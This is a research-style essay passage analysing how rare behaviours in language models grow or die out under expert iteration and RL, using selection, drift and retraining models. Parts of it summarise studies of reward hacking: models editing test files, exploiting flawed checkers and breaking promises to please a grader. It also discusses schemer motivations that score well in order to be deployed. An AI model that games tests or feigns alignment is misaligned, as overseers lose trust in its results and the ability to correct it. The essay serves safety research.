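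These runs used policy gradients, but the mechanism should also operate in expert iteration. If the kept set has no limit per prompt, the first small step of fine-tuning on it points in the same direction as a plain policy-gradient step. Raising the probability of a correct answer also lowers the probability of every wrong answer to that problem, even without an explicit penalty for failures. Keeping an equal number of answers per prompt divides each prompt's weight by its pass rate, which favors hard prompts. The size of the effect could be very different, because fine-tuning moves toward a fixed kept set while policy-gradient training samples new answers at every step.

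The shared error in this experiment is a single two-digit answer, planted in the model beforehand. In a language model, a shared error would more likely be a method, such as editing the test file, which works on any coding task, whereas a faulty program that slips past one task's tests works only on that task. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, but they haven't tested this on a language model. In their own setting, at the normal learning rate, accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the one wrong answer that worked everywhere than after removing the same number of scattered errors. At three times that rate, it was 38 points higher.

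### Selecting a behavior or the reasoning behind it

A model might edit test files out of a narrow habit or because it reasoned about the grader. If the habit and the reasoning lead to passing equally often, a filter that checks only results can't favor one over the other.

Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model that has an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking. Both succeed equally often on the training tasks, but only the aligned one also succeeds on other tasks. Three runs that started with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable success rates during training, but only the run that started with more aligned thinking did well on tasks outside training.

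In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe in general terms what training selects in such cases. Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that affects its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the model's choices across many contexts would change without it, and training selects a pattern when that influence grows. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions expected to lead to some outcome, such as high reward.

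In their account, two things determine which patterns end up with the most influence. One is fitness, or how much the behavior a pattern causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. The other is an implicit prior, which includes everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as what the model learned from human text. For expert iteration, fitness corresponds roughly to the advantage w, and much of the prior corresponds to the starting share.

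To judge fitness, they draw a diagram of causes and effects that runs from the model's actions, through test results and reward, to the pattern's influence once the model is in use. Three kinds of motivation can reach the maximum:

- Reward-seekers pursue reward, which is the immediate cause of selection.
- Schemers pursue something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power, and score well in training in order to be deployed.
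- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, which together earn the maximum reward on the training tasks.

When the reward is flawed, training can favor behavior that goes against the developers' intentions. For example, if disobeying an instruction earns more reward, training favors motivations that lead to disobedience.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to favor more general motivations. A kludge of narrow habits may include none that suits a new kind of task, while a model that reasons about reward may work out what will score well. Training on each such task then strengthens the more general motivation. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a small set of narrow habits could be enough to score well. Developers also select among finished models. For instance, they could offer a model high reward for a harmful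 act and decline to deploy it if it accepts. This would make reward-seeking less fit overall.

Readers of the post raised several objections. Oliver Habryka pointed out that it leaves out reflection, in which a capable AI may examine and change its own motivations. Mallen later agreed and added that reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Another commenter objected to the claim that scheming is more likely because many different long-term goals lead to it, arguing that the number of possible goals is weak evidence unless we also know which ones neural networks tend to learn. A third argued that the first dangerous systems will be far from optimal, so it is more useful to study the prior than maximal fitness.

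The post concedes much of this last point: many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have been rewarded. The objection is even stronger for the three-round runs common in expert iteration. With w = 2, such a run would raise a motivation from 30% to 77%, but a motivation that started at 0.1% would stay below 1%.

### How varied tasks could favor reward-seeking

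*Physics of RL*, a blog post from 2026, turns the argument about general motivations into a toy model. On each task an answer is reward-seeking with probability p. Reward-seeking answers earn an average reward of s, and all other answers earn l, so the model's average reward is

R = ps + (1−p)l.

The difference s − l is called the skill gap. Both skills can improve during training, whereas the pass rates a and b in the ideal model stay fixed. Gradient ascent on R then changes three log-odds at these rates:

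| Quantity | Rate of change of its log-odds |
|---|---|
| Share of reward-seeking, p | α_p · p(1−p) · (s − l) |
| Reward-seeking skill, s | α_s · p · s(1−s) |
| Local skill, l | α_l · (1−p) · l(1−l) |

The constants α, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast each quantity can change. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. When reward-seeking is rare, the model practices ordinary answers almost exclusively, and the skill gap may close before reward-seeking spreads. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large skill advantage and local skill improves slowly. It can also win after starting with less skill if its own skill improves fast enough.

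Training on many tasks changes the outcome because updates from one task transfer to others. If a fraction c of each task's updates transfers to every other task, training on N similar tasks multiplies the rate of change by 1 + (N−1)c. This fraction can differ between the three quantities. Tricks that exploit one task's tests may be useless on another, while a habit of considering what the grader will reward could carry over to most tasks.

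Suppose reward-seeking starts at a 0.1% share, reward-seeking answers always get a reward of 0.8, ordinary answers start at 0.4, and all learnabilities are 1. On a single task, ordinary answers catch up after about eight units of time, when reward-seeking's share is still close to 0.1%. If reward-seeking transfers completely between tasks and local skill doesn't transfer at all, it takes roughly 700 tasks for reward-seeking to take over before ordinary answers catch up. If its starting share is 0.01%, it takes roughly 7,000 tasks.

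This inverse relation fits the main result of *Physics of RL*, that a log-log plot of the number of tasks needed against the starting share is close to a straight line. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying similarity gave the same kind of relation, under the assumption that reward-seeking improves performance on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

The task numbers don't apply to expert iteration. An ideal round ends when the model matches the kept set, so training on 100 similar tasks raises the behavior's share on those tasks no more than training on one. Varied tasks would instead help by supplying prompts on which ordinary answers still fail, which would keep w above 1 for longer.

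The post describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at ordinary answers does not improve reward-seeking ones, although both need the same math or coding ability. If ordinary practice improved both, reward-seeking would win more easily.

One commenter wanted the post's model to account for the extra effort of reward-seeking, which may not be worthwhile if reasoning about the grader adds only a little to what the trained model can already do. This effort could be a real disadvantage in expert iteration, since extra reasoning about grading could push an answer past a length limit like Chaudhry's. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, so this isn't unique to reward-seeking. Another thought the post conflated whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats its own grading as something it can influence.

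The post proposes testing the model by fine-tuning language models to have a known skill gap and a known starting share of reward-seeking, then training them on one task or many and measuring how much transfers. Existing evidence is less direct, but it suggests that training can strengthen something broader than a single hack. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then measured how much the copies' behavior differed.

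Two of the tested models had learned to edit test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The invented documents discussed coding style and never mentioned editing tests. Even so, the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit tests shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why these models also adapted their coding style to the grader.

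Højmark and colleagues also tested checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The early checkpoint already responded somewhat to what it read about the grader, so the run doesn't show whether the tendency could have grown from one answer in a thousand.

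## How finite samples lose a rare behavior

Unlike the ideal model, a real round samples a limited number of answers. If a behavior appears in none of them, the filter cannot make it more common, no matter how often answers with that behavior would have passed.

Each answer lacks the behavior with probability 1−p, so N independent answers all lack it with probability

(1−p)^N.

The chance of seeing no examples of a behavior with a 0.1% share is 61% with 500 answers, 37% with 1,000 and 5% with 3,000. For a behavior with a small share p, it takes about 3/p answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even the 19,200 answers in Chaudhry's large draw would miss a one-in-100,000 behavior about 83% of the time.

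Answers that show the behavior must also pass the filter. If they pass at rate a, the chance that the kept set contains none of them is (1−pa)^N. With N = 1,000 answers, a share of p = 0.1% and a pass rate of a = 80%, that chance is 45%. Limiting the number of answers kept per prompt raises the chance further, because it discards some answers that passed.

### One prompt or every prompt

These figures assume that the behavior can appear on any prompt. Suppose a round has 1,000 prompts with 8 answers each. A general habit that appears in 0.1% of answers, such as reasoning about the grader, will turn up about 8 times, and the chance that it never appears is 0.03%. A trick that works on a single prompt has 8 chances to appear instead of 8,000. If 0.1% of the answers to that prompt use the trick, the chance that it appears at least once is 0.8%. Even with 192 answers per prompt, as in Chaudhry's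 large draw, the chance would be only about 17%.

When the trick turns up, it makes up at least an eighth of the sampled answers to its prompt, which is 125 times its true share. Its average share over many runs is still 0.1%, but most runs have none of it and a few have far more than that. Finding the trick also helps little in later rounds if they use new prompts, because it doesn't work on them.

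In policy-gradient training, an update that misses a rare answer can make that answer rarer. GRPO learns from a prompt only if the group of answers to it includes both passes and failures. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that a group of N answers meets this condition but misses a rare kind of correct answer. If the rare kind has probability τ and the prompt's overall pass rate is μ, the chance is

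(1−τ)^N − (μ−τ)^N − (1−μ)^N.

With τ = 0.1% and μ = 50%, the chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare answer is 50% for groups of two, 98% for groups of eight and 5% for groups of 3,000. Groups of two often produce no update, and groups of 3,000 usually include the rare answer. With groups of eight, nearly every update reinforces other correct answers but not the rare one. Plyusov and colleagues show that the missed answers can then lose probability even while the total probability of a correct answer rises. The loss would be greater with ideal retraining in expert iteration, where a single miss would reduce the trick's probability to zero.

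### Drift

Chance also changes the share of behaviors that do appear in the sample. Biologists call this drift, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares it to rare surnames disappearing from small villages even though nothing selects against them.

The standard model of drift, the Wright–Fisher model, fills each of the N places in the next generation with an independent random draw from the current one. A variant with share p then has an average share of p in the next generation, with a variance of p(1−p)/N. For a share of 0.1% and 1,000 places, the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the share itself. With 100,000 places, it is 0.01 points.

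Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this model is exact for a very simple language model trained on its own output. The language model draws each word independently, according to the word's frequency in a body of text, and its output replaces the whole text every round. A word that fills k of the M places in the text eventually disappears with probability 1−k/M and otherwise takes over the entire text. A word that occurs only once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round. If each round replaces only a quarter of the text, that chance falls to about 19%, but the word is just as likely to disappear eventually.

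Riis also ran the loop on the writings of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 41% to 47% of each author's vocabulary remained. A smaller share of three-word sequences survived, about a sixth to a fifth, because all three words had to survive and appear together in the right order. When each round replaced a quarter of the text, 83% to 86% of the vocabulary remained.

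Reusing data from earlier rounds should slow drift in expert iteration too. Wang and colleagues trained on everything accepted so far, so a behavior that entered their training data once would have stayed there. Its share would still shrink as the data grew, unless later rounds added more examples of it.

### The survival of a single copy

A favored variant can also disappear by chance while it is rare. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, explains how Fisher calculated this risk. While a variant is rare, its copies hardly affect one another, so we can treat each one as starting its own family line. Fisher assumed that the number of copies each one leaves in the next generation follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of many independent, individually unlikely events.

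In expert iteration, a copy is an answer in the kept set that shows the behavior. Suppose the kept set always holds K answers and one of them shows it. With ideal retraining, the behavior's share in the new model is 1/K. Filtering multiplies that share by about w, so the next kept set contains w copies on average, and it contains none with probability e^(−w). The line dies out only if every copy in the next kept set starts a line that dies out. If s is the chance that a line started by one copy survives, this condition gives

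s = 1 − e^(−ws).

| Advantage w | One copy disappears in the next round | One copy's line survives | At least one of eight lines survives | Copies needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 33% | 18% | 79% | 24 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 99.9% | 6 |
| 2 | 14% | 80% | Over 99.99% | 3 |

A behavior with a 10% advantage (w = 1.1) that starts from one copy dies out more than four times out of five. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane found that the probability of survival, s, is roughly 2(w−1) when the advantage is small. This gives 20% for w = 1.1, close to the exact 18%, but 100% for w = 1.5. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) uses an exact solution that also works for large advantages, and finds a 41.7% chance of extinction at w = 1.5, so s is 58.3%.

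The risk of losing a behavior by chance falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Chaudhry's large draw would have kept roughly eight copies of a one-in-a-thousand behavior. Starting from eight copies, a behavior with an advantage of 1.5 or more is very unlikely to be lost by chance. Drift is still a serious risk for behaviors with small advantages, but these would hardly spread in three rounds even without it. In a three-round run, drift therefore matters most when the kept set is small or the behavior starts well below one in a thousand.

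Chance can also determine which of several favored behaviors spreads. Charlesworth notes that populations under the same selection pressure may adapt through different mutations, as human populations have in evolving resistance to malaria. Two training runs with the same model and filter could likewise end up with different behaviors if each behavior started out in only a few samples.

Estimating a behavior's advantage only from runs in which it survived makes the advantage look larger than it is. With w = 1.1, a line started by one copy has a 44% chance of lasting three rounds. After those rounds, the average is 1.3 copies across all lines but 3.1 across surviving lines. Researchers who looked only at the survivors would estimate an advantage of about 1.45 per round.

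The calculation assumes a constant kept-set size, a constant advantage, independent copies and exact retraining. The first assumption matters most, and developers can easily break it. If they generate twice as many answers in the next round, a single copy leaves 2w copies on average, and at w = 1.1 its chance of disappearing in that round falls from 33% to 11%. The kept set also grows when the model's pass rate rises, and shrinks when developers switch to harder prompts. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* considers variants that are less likely to be lost early because they enlarge their own population. However, one extra passing answer among thousands enlarges the kept set too little to make much difference.

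### How a missed behavior can return

A gene that disappears from an isolated population returns only if the same mutation happens again. In Riis's simplest model, a missing word can never return, because the model gives it zero probability. Riis doesn't claim that transformers behave this way. A neural network gives almost every possible answer some probability, so missing a behavior in one round usually lowers its share of answers without removing it. If retraining then cuts its share from 0.1% to 0.05%, the next 1,000 answers still have a 39% chance of including it.

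Each round that misses the behavior makes it less likely to return, though. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) analyze this for policy-gradient training in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. The chance that a rare kind of solution appears among G samples is at most G times its share, and the expected size of the update to its log-odds also shrinks toward zero as the share does. Their remedy is to store one verified example of each kind of solution the model has found and keep training on it, so the model doesn't have to find that kind again. Reusing earlier data in expert iteration has a similar effect.

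A behavior can even become more common without appearing in the sample, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. After Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on math, binary search became more common in its answers to a coding question.

The comparison with genes also treats each behavior as either present or absent. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, use the Wright–Fisher model to explain how language models lose words. For image generators retrained on their own images, they use a different model, in which selection gradually shifts the average of a continuous trait, such as height in people.

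Attention to grading could be a trait of this kind. Suppose it varies between answers along a bell curve, and only the top 0.1% of answers discuss the grader explicitly. If milder attention helps answers pass, and selection raises the average by half a standard deviation, about 0.5% of answers will do so. This could happen even if none of the kept answers discussed the grader explicitly.

### Measuring rates this low

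Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a rare behavior is spreading. If none of N answers shows it, its share could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. To distinguish a share of 0.1% from 0.2% by two standard errors, researchers need about 12,000 answers from each round. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in safety evaluations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to address it by extrapolating from the queries most likely to produce a behavior, because even very low probabilities add up over many queries.

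Another approach is importance sampling. Researchers sample from a second model that shows the behavior often, then weight each example by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the second. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers create the second model by steering the original's internal activations toward unsafe answers. They report low-variance estimates of the probability of harmful outputs, using fewer samples than direct counting would need.

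EleutherAI, an AI research group, found in 2026 that importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates. The group used coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers and hints about how to exploit them. It trained the open model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some kinds of exploit and tested it on others. To estimate how often the model would produce exploits, the group fine-tuned a second copy on exploit solutions without reasoning. It then had the original model continue from the first few words of the copy's reasoning, and weighted the resulting exploits by how likely the original was to begin with those words. It compared these estimates with rates counted directly from ordinary attempts.

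| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Exploits with no exploit-related words in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Not reported |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 3 of 4 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 35 of 56 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 32 of 192 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | Not reported |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate came from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 7 in 10,000, but even the low end is far above the estimate. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. At checkpoint 76, the estimate exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

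The early estimates failed because the method started the model off with reasoning about an exploit, whereas most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed checker accepted. Reasoning about exploits became common only later in training. This evidence comes from searching the reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass", which could have missed reasoning phrased in other ways.

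If early exploits are mostly accidental, the rate of hacking is a poor estimate of how common reward-seeking is at the start. A model could exploit the checker three times in 10,000 attempts but reason about exploiting it much less often.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend separated every kind of exploit that later became common from every kind that didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten in which the exploit didn't become common came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the task was much easier than predicting what a single training run will do.

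The study used supervised fine-tuning on planted exploits and did not select for the model's own successes. The rise in the measured rate from 0.03% to 35% therefore shows how quickly the model learned from examples. It does not show how quickly selection would have spread an exploit the model found by itself.

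## How much of each round's selection survives retraining

In practice, fine-tuning copies the kept set only partly. In Chaudhry's single-round runs, every kept answer was correct and none had reached the length limit, so a model that copied them perfectly would always answer correctly and stop in time. After fine-tuning, 51% to 54% of the model's sampled answers to test puzzles were correct, up from 42.5%. With greedy decoding, 1.7% to 3.3% of answers still hit the length limit, down from 4.3%. The test puzzles were new to the model, and solving them takes ability as well as imitation, but stopping in time is a simpler habit and it also carried over only partly.

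Transmission, h, measures how much of a behavior's gain from selection survives retraining. It is the fraction of the gap between the behavior's log-odds in the starting model and its log-odds in the kept set that retraining closes. It is 0 if retraining changes nothing and 1 if the model ends up matching the kept set.

### Continuing from the last checkpoint or restarting

A toy model, which is not a published result, illustrates why the starting point of each retraining matters. It assumes that w and h are the same in every round and that there is no random variation.

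Let L_t be the behavior's log-odds after t rounds. Filtering raises them to L_t + ln w in the kept set. If training continues from the last checkpoint, it starts at L_t and covers a fraction h of the added distance:

L_{t+1} = L_t + h ln w.

Each round then multiplies the odds by w^h, so the odds grow without limit. A low h slows the spread but doesn't stop it. With w = 2, a behavior that starts at 0.1% needs 13 rounds to reach a majority if h = 0.8, compared with 10 if h = 1.

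If training restarts from the base model, it starts at L_0 every time and has to cover all the earlier gains again:

L_{t+1} = L_0 + h(L_t + ln w − L_0).

Writing G_t for the total gain, L_t − L_0, this becomes G_{t+1} = h(G_t + ln w). Every restart shrinks the earlier gains by a factor of h, and growth ends when this loss equals what the filter adds. The total gain can therefore never exceed

h ln w / (1−h).

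For w = 2 and h = 0.8, the limit is 4 ln 2, which multiplies the odds by 16. The behavior rises from 0.1% to about 1.6% and stays there. With h = 0.95, the limit is 19 ln 2, which multiplies the odds by more than 500,000, enough for the behavior to take over almost completely.

| Transmission h (w = 2, starting share 0.1%) | Continuing: share after 3 rounds | Continuing: rounds to a majority | Restarting: share after 3 rounds | Restarting: highest share ever reached |
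|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 20 | 0.18% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.53% | 13 | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.65% | 12 | 0.54% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 0.72% | 11 | 0.65% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.79% | 10 | 0.79% | 100% |

With w = 2, the behavior can reach a majority in a restarted run only if h is above about 0.91. A larger advantage lowers this threshold, to about 0.81 for w = 5. Restarting makes little difference in a run of three rounds, because the gains have had little time to fade. It becomes decisive in longer runs, such as the 16 and 36 restarted rounds of Zelikman and colleagues.

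Using the same h for rare and common behaviors probably overstates it for the rare ones. In the one-parameter model from the comparison with policy gradients, the pull toward the kept set is tiny for a rare behavior. Training that gives h = 0.8 for a behavior in half of all answers would give an h of only about 0.01 for a behavior in one answer in a thousand. Large networks can learn a lot from a few examples, so the real h for a rare behavior could be much higher, but h probably still varies with how common the behavior is.

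### Direct comparisons of the two starting points

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, by training them on a small set of examples. In each later cycle, they trained a model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

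In the supervised fine-tuning runs, each cycle restarted from the original model and no filter favored the trait. The toy model then has w = 1, so the gain from the initial examples should be multiplied by h each cycle. The traits did mostly fade or hold steady. A mystical, effusive persona held steady when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 examples, and with enough initial examples it lasted at least 20 cycles. With h = 0.95, the gain in log-odds would fall to 36% after 20 cycles, so transmission in these runs was probably very close to 1. But a persona like this shows up in most of the training examples, which gives the model far more to imitate than a behavior found in 0.2% of a kept set.

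Traits occasionally grew even without a filter. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. This happened in 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents instead of chat answers. In chat runs, superstitious optimism grew when the model began with 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40, but with 26 initial examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When they repeated the later cycles with new random seeds, superstitious optimism grew again in none of ten attempts, and sycophancy did in five of ten. With so few examples per cycle, the growth looks more like drift than selection.

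Roe and colleagues compared the two starting points using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. They took the preferred answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. Traits grew under a wide range of settings when training continued from the last checkpoint, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly didn't grow when it restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its growth stopped after the second cycle.

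The toy model predicts this pattern, with accumulation in one case and an early limit in the other. The numbers don't carry over to expert iteration, because the DPO pairs push the model away from its original behavior in every cycle, while fine-tuning on a kept set moves the model only as far as the behavior in that set.

*Break Step* (2026) reports a case in which language models were retrained repeatedly on their own unfiltered text and the starting point made no difference. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the continuing and restarted versions had matching output diversity and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after three generations, and the continuing version stayed level through the fifth. The toy model also predicts no difference, because ln w is zero without a filter, so continuing has no selection to accumulate.

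Other comparisons measured accuracy and did not track particular behaviors. In 2023, Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the previous round's model on code generation. The two did about equally well on the benchmark used for training, but restarting did substantially better on a separate one. *LLM2LLM* (2024) found restarting up to 9% more accurate in a related method, which adds generated examples to a small starting dataset, and attributed the difference to overfitting. Accuracy therefore gives developers a reason to restart, and restarting would also limit how far rare behaviors spread.

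In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) continued training the current model in every round, using its own best-of-n answers. They found this far more sample-efficient than always drawing the answers from the starting checkpoint. But as the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Averaging its weights with the starting model's recovered some of these abilities but lowered the reward somewhat.

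Weight averaging could act as a partial restart if developers did it after every round. If the log-odds changed in proportion to the weights, averaging halfway back to the original model each time would give G_{t+1} = (G_t + h ln w)/2. The total gain could then never exceed h ln w, the amount one round adds when training continues from the last checkpoint.

### Slow shifts between answer formats

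*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) tracked competing behaviors through expert iteration. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on mathematical text that included up to three collections of worked solutions. The solutions in one collection, TinyGSM, were Python functions with a fixed name. Those in another used code between special tags, and those in the third used ordinary language. Each format was easy to recognize, so the researchers could count how often the models used it.

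For expert iteration, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They kept the correct answers, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the base model for two passes on the remaining answers. They ran three rounds on models with 150 million parameters and two rounds on models with a billion. The smaller models shifted modestly toward the TinyGSM format and the larger ones toward ordinary language. In the mixture of all three formats, none came to dominate.

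The same models changed much faster under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. With all three formats in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM within its first pass through the training problems. In another mixture, TinyGSM initially made up 28% of answers and the tagged code 62%, but TinyGSM still took over during the first pass. PPO also produced more accurate models. One model trained on extra copies of TinyGSM reached almost 60% accuracy with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

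Zhao and colleagues suggest that expert iteration shifted more slowly because every round restarted from the base model. They did not run a version that continued from the last checkpoint, so this remains a hypothesis.

In the toy model, restarting explains only part of such a slowdown. Over three rounds, a continuing run gains 3h ln w and a restarted run gains (h + h² + h³) ln w. The restarted run gains 81% as much as the continuing run at h = 0.8, and 58% as much at h = 0.5. Restarting would explain most of the slowdown only if transmission were very low.

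The number of updates probably mattered as well. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and PPO updated the model after every batch of 64, so the model changed more than a hundred times in one pass. Expert iteration sampled from only three versions of the model during the run. Removing duplicates may also have held TinyGSM back, since its solutions are more uniform than ordinary language.

Chaudhry's results also suggest that restarting isn't the whole explanation. Chaudhry started each round from the last checkpoint, but three rounds still recovered only 3.2 of the 10.9 points by which GRPO outperformed a single round of filtering and fine-tuning. GRPO drew its answers from 300 successive versions of the model and also learned from failed answers. However, this comparison measured accuracy, and a format could respond differently.

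Policy-gradient training can also include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. When Zhao and colleagues increased this penalty in PPO, the TinyGSM format still became dominant, but the model kept giving some answers in ordinary language. The formats in these experiments were already common before training, so we can't tell from these runs whether a behavior that starts in one answer in a thousand can spread.

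### Mixing in original data

Developers can also limit the spread of a behavior by adding original data to every round. Suppose a share m of each training set comes from data in which the behavior has its original share p₀, and the rest comes from the kept set. If retraining copies this mixture perfectly, the toy model becomes

p_{t+1} = m·p₀ + (1−m) · w·p_t / (1 + (w−1)p_t).

While the behavior is rare, the last fraction is close to w·p_t. Each round then multiplies the share by about (1−m)w and adds the small amount m·p₀. Sustained growth from a low share requires

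w > 1/(1−m).

The behavior's share settles near m·p₀ / (1 − (1−m)w) below this threshold and near ((1−m)w − 1)/(w−1) above it. When half the training data is original (m = 0.5), the threshold is w = 2. A behavior with w = 1.5 then rises from 0.1% to only 0.2%, while one with w = 4 ends up in about a third of all answers.

| Original data in each round | Advantage needed to keep growing | Final share, w = 1.5 | Final share, w = 2 | Final share, w = 4 |
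|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 70% | 80% | 87% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 33% |
| 75% | 4 | 0.12% | 0.15% | 1.6% |

A small amount of original data does little to stop a behavior with a sizable advantage. But when the kept set includes every passing answer, w is at most 1/b, where b is the pass rate of ordinary answers, so no rare behavior can keep growing if m is greater than 1 − b. At the 41% pass rate in Chaudhry's large draw, this would take a training set with at least 59% original data. The required amount falls as the model improves and b rises. A behavior below the threshold disappears if the original data contains no examples of it.

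Ferbach and colleagues prove a matching result for their model of users who pick one of K samples, in which K plays the role of the largest possible advantage. If K is below 1/(1−m), the distribution stays close to that of the original data in every round. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, never exceeds

ln[ m / (1 − (1−m)K) ].

The expression inside the logarithm is also the largest factor by which any kind of output can become more common. With K = 4 and 80% original data, for example, no kind of output can become more than four times as common.

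They also prove that original data doesn't cancel the selection entirely. In every round after the start, the average of e^r, where r is a sample's reward, exceeds its value in the original data by at least

m²(1−m) · ((K−1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^{r*},

where the variance is that of the original data and r* is the highest reward within reach. They also repeated the run that rewarded a classifier's confidence, this time with two-thirds real images in the training data. The classes, which had become unequal without real images, now stayed about equal, while the average reward rose for a time and then leveled off.

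These results assume a filter that always favors the same things. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. Human raters might drift in this way, but a program that checks integers does not.

Without original data, their model has many possible end points, each with a single kind of output and users who prefer it. They prove that an output with a large enough head start takes over, but the conditions of the proof require it to make up at least three-quarters of the model's output already. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rare behavior would win. With enough original data, there is only one end point, and the process reaches it from any start. If preferences stay fixed and K is very large, an output with selection weight f settles at

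p*(x) = m·p₀(x) / (1 − (1−m)·f(x)/f̄),

where f̄ is the average weight. For a rare behavior, f/f̄ is close to w, so this is the same level as in the toy model.

The theorem on drifting preferences requires an extreme amount of original data, but far less was enough in practice. Even if users barely favor one output over another, the theorem's condition allows at most a sixth of the training data to be synthetic. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, it allows about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with users who initially preferred airplanes. Airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% when the generator was retrained only on selected images. With 90% real images, all ten classes stayed near 10%, and the same happened when users initially preferred cats.

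In another run, half the images were real, and the four monitored classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. This fits the toy model, in which a class that starts at 10% cannot fall below 5% when half the data is original. Even with only a third real images, each of the four classes stayed above 8% when the real images were weighted to favor them.

### Where the comparison with genes fails

A gene usually passes to the next generation unchanged, so a rare one can spread without dilution. Fine-tuning has no such unit. It adjusts parameters that also produce other behaviors, and the retrained model can express a trait in a form its predecessor never used.

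In Roe and colleagues' runs, the trait often changed as it grew. One model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism, but by then its answers were mostly repeated emojis associated with luck. Under DPO, the mystical persona decayed into short, repetitive sentences. Both cases would qualify as successful spread if we only counted answers that show the trait, even though the model had stopped doing what the original examples demonstrated.

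The advantage of a behavior can change too, so initial pass rates can predict the wrong winner. In one PPO run by Zhao and colleagues, a billion-parameter model was at first more accurate with TinyGSM code than in ordinary language, and it used ordinary language least of all the formats. Ordinary language still became its main format. They attribute this preference to the larger model's greater capacity for solving problems in words.

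The format that spreads may not be the more accurate one. In two PPO runs, 150-million-parameter models started with similar proportions of TinyGSM and tagged code, and TinyGSM was the more accurate format in both. The model whose original training data included four copies of the tagged-code collection switched to TinyGSM, while the one with eight copies switched to tagged code and became less accurate overall. What a model learned before the first round can therefore affect which behavior spreads, even when the starting proportions are similar.

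## Experiments that follow rare behaviors through training

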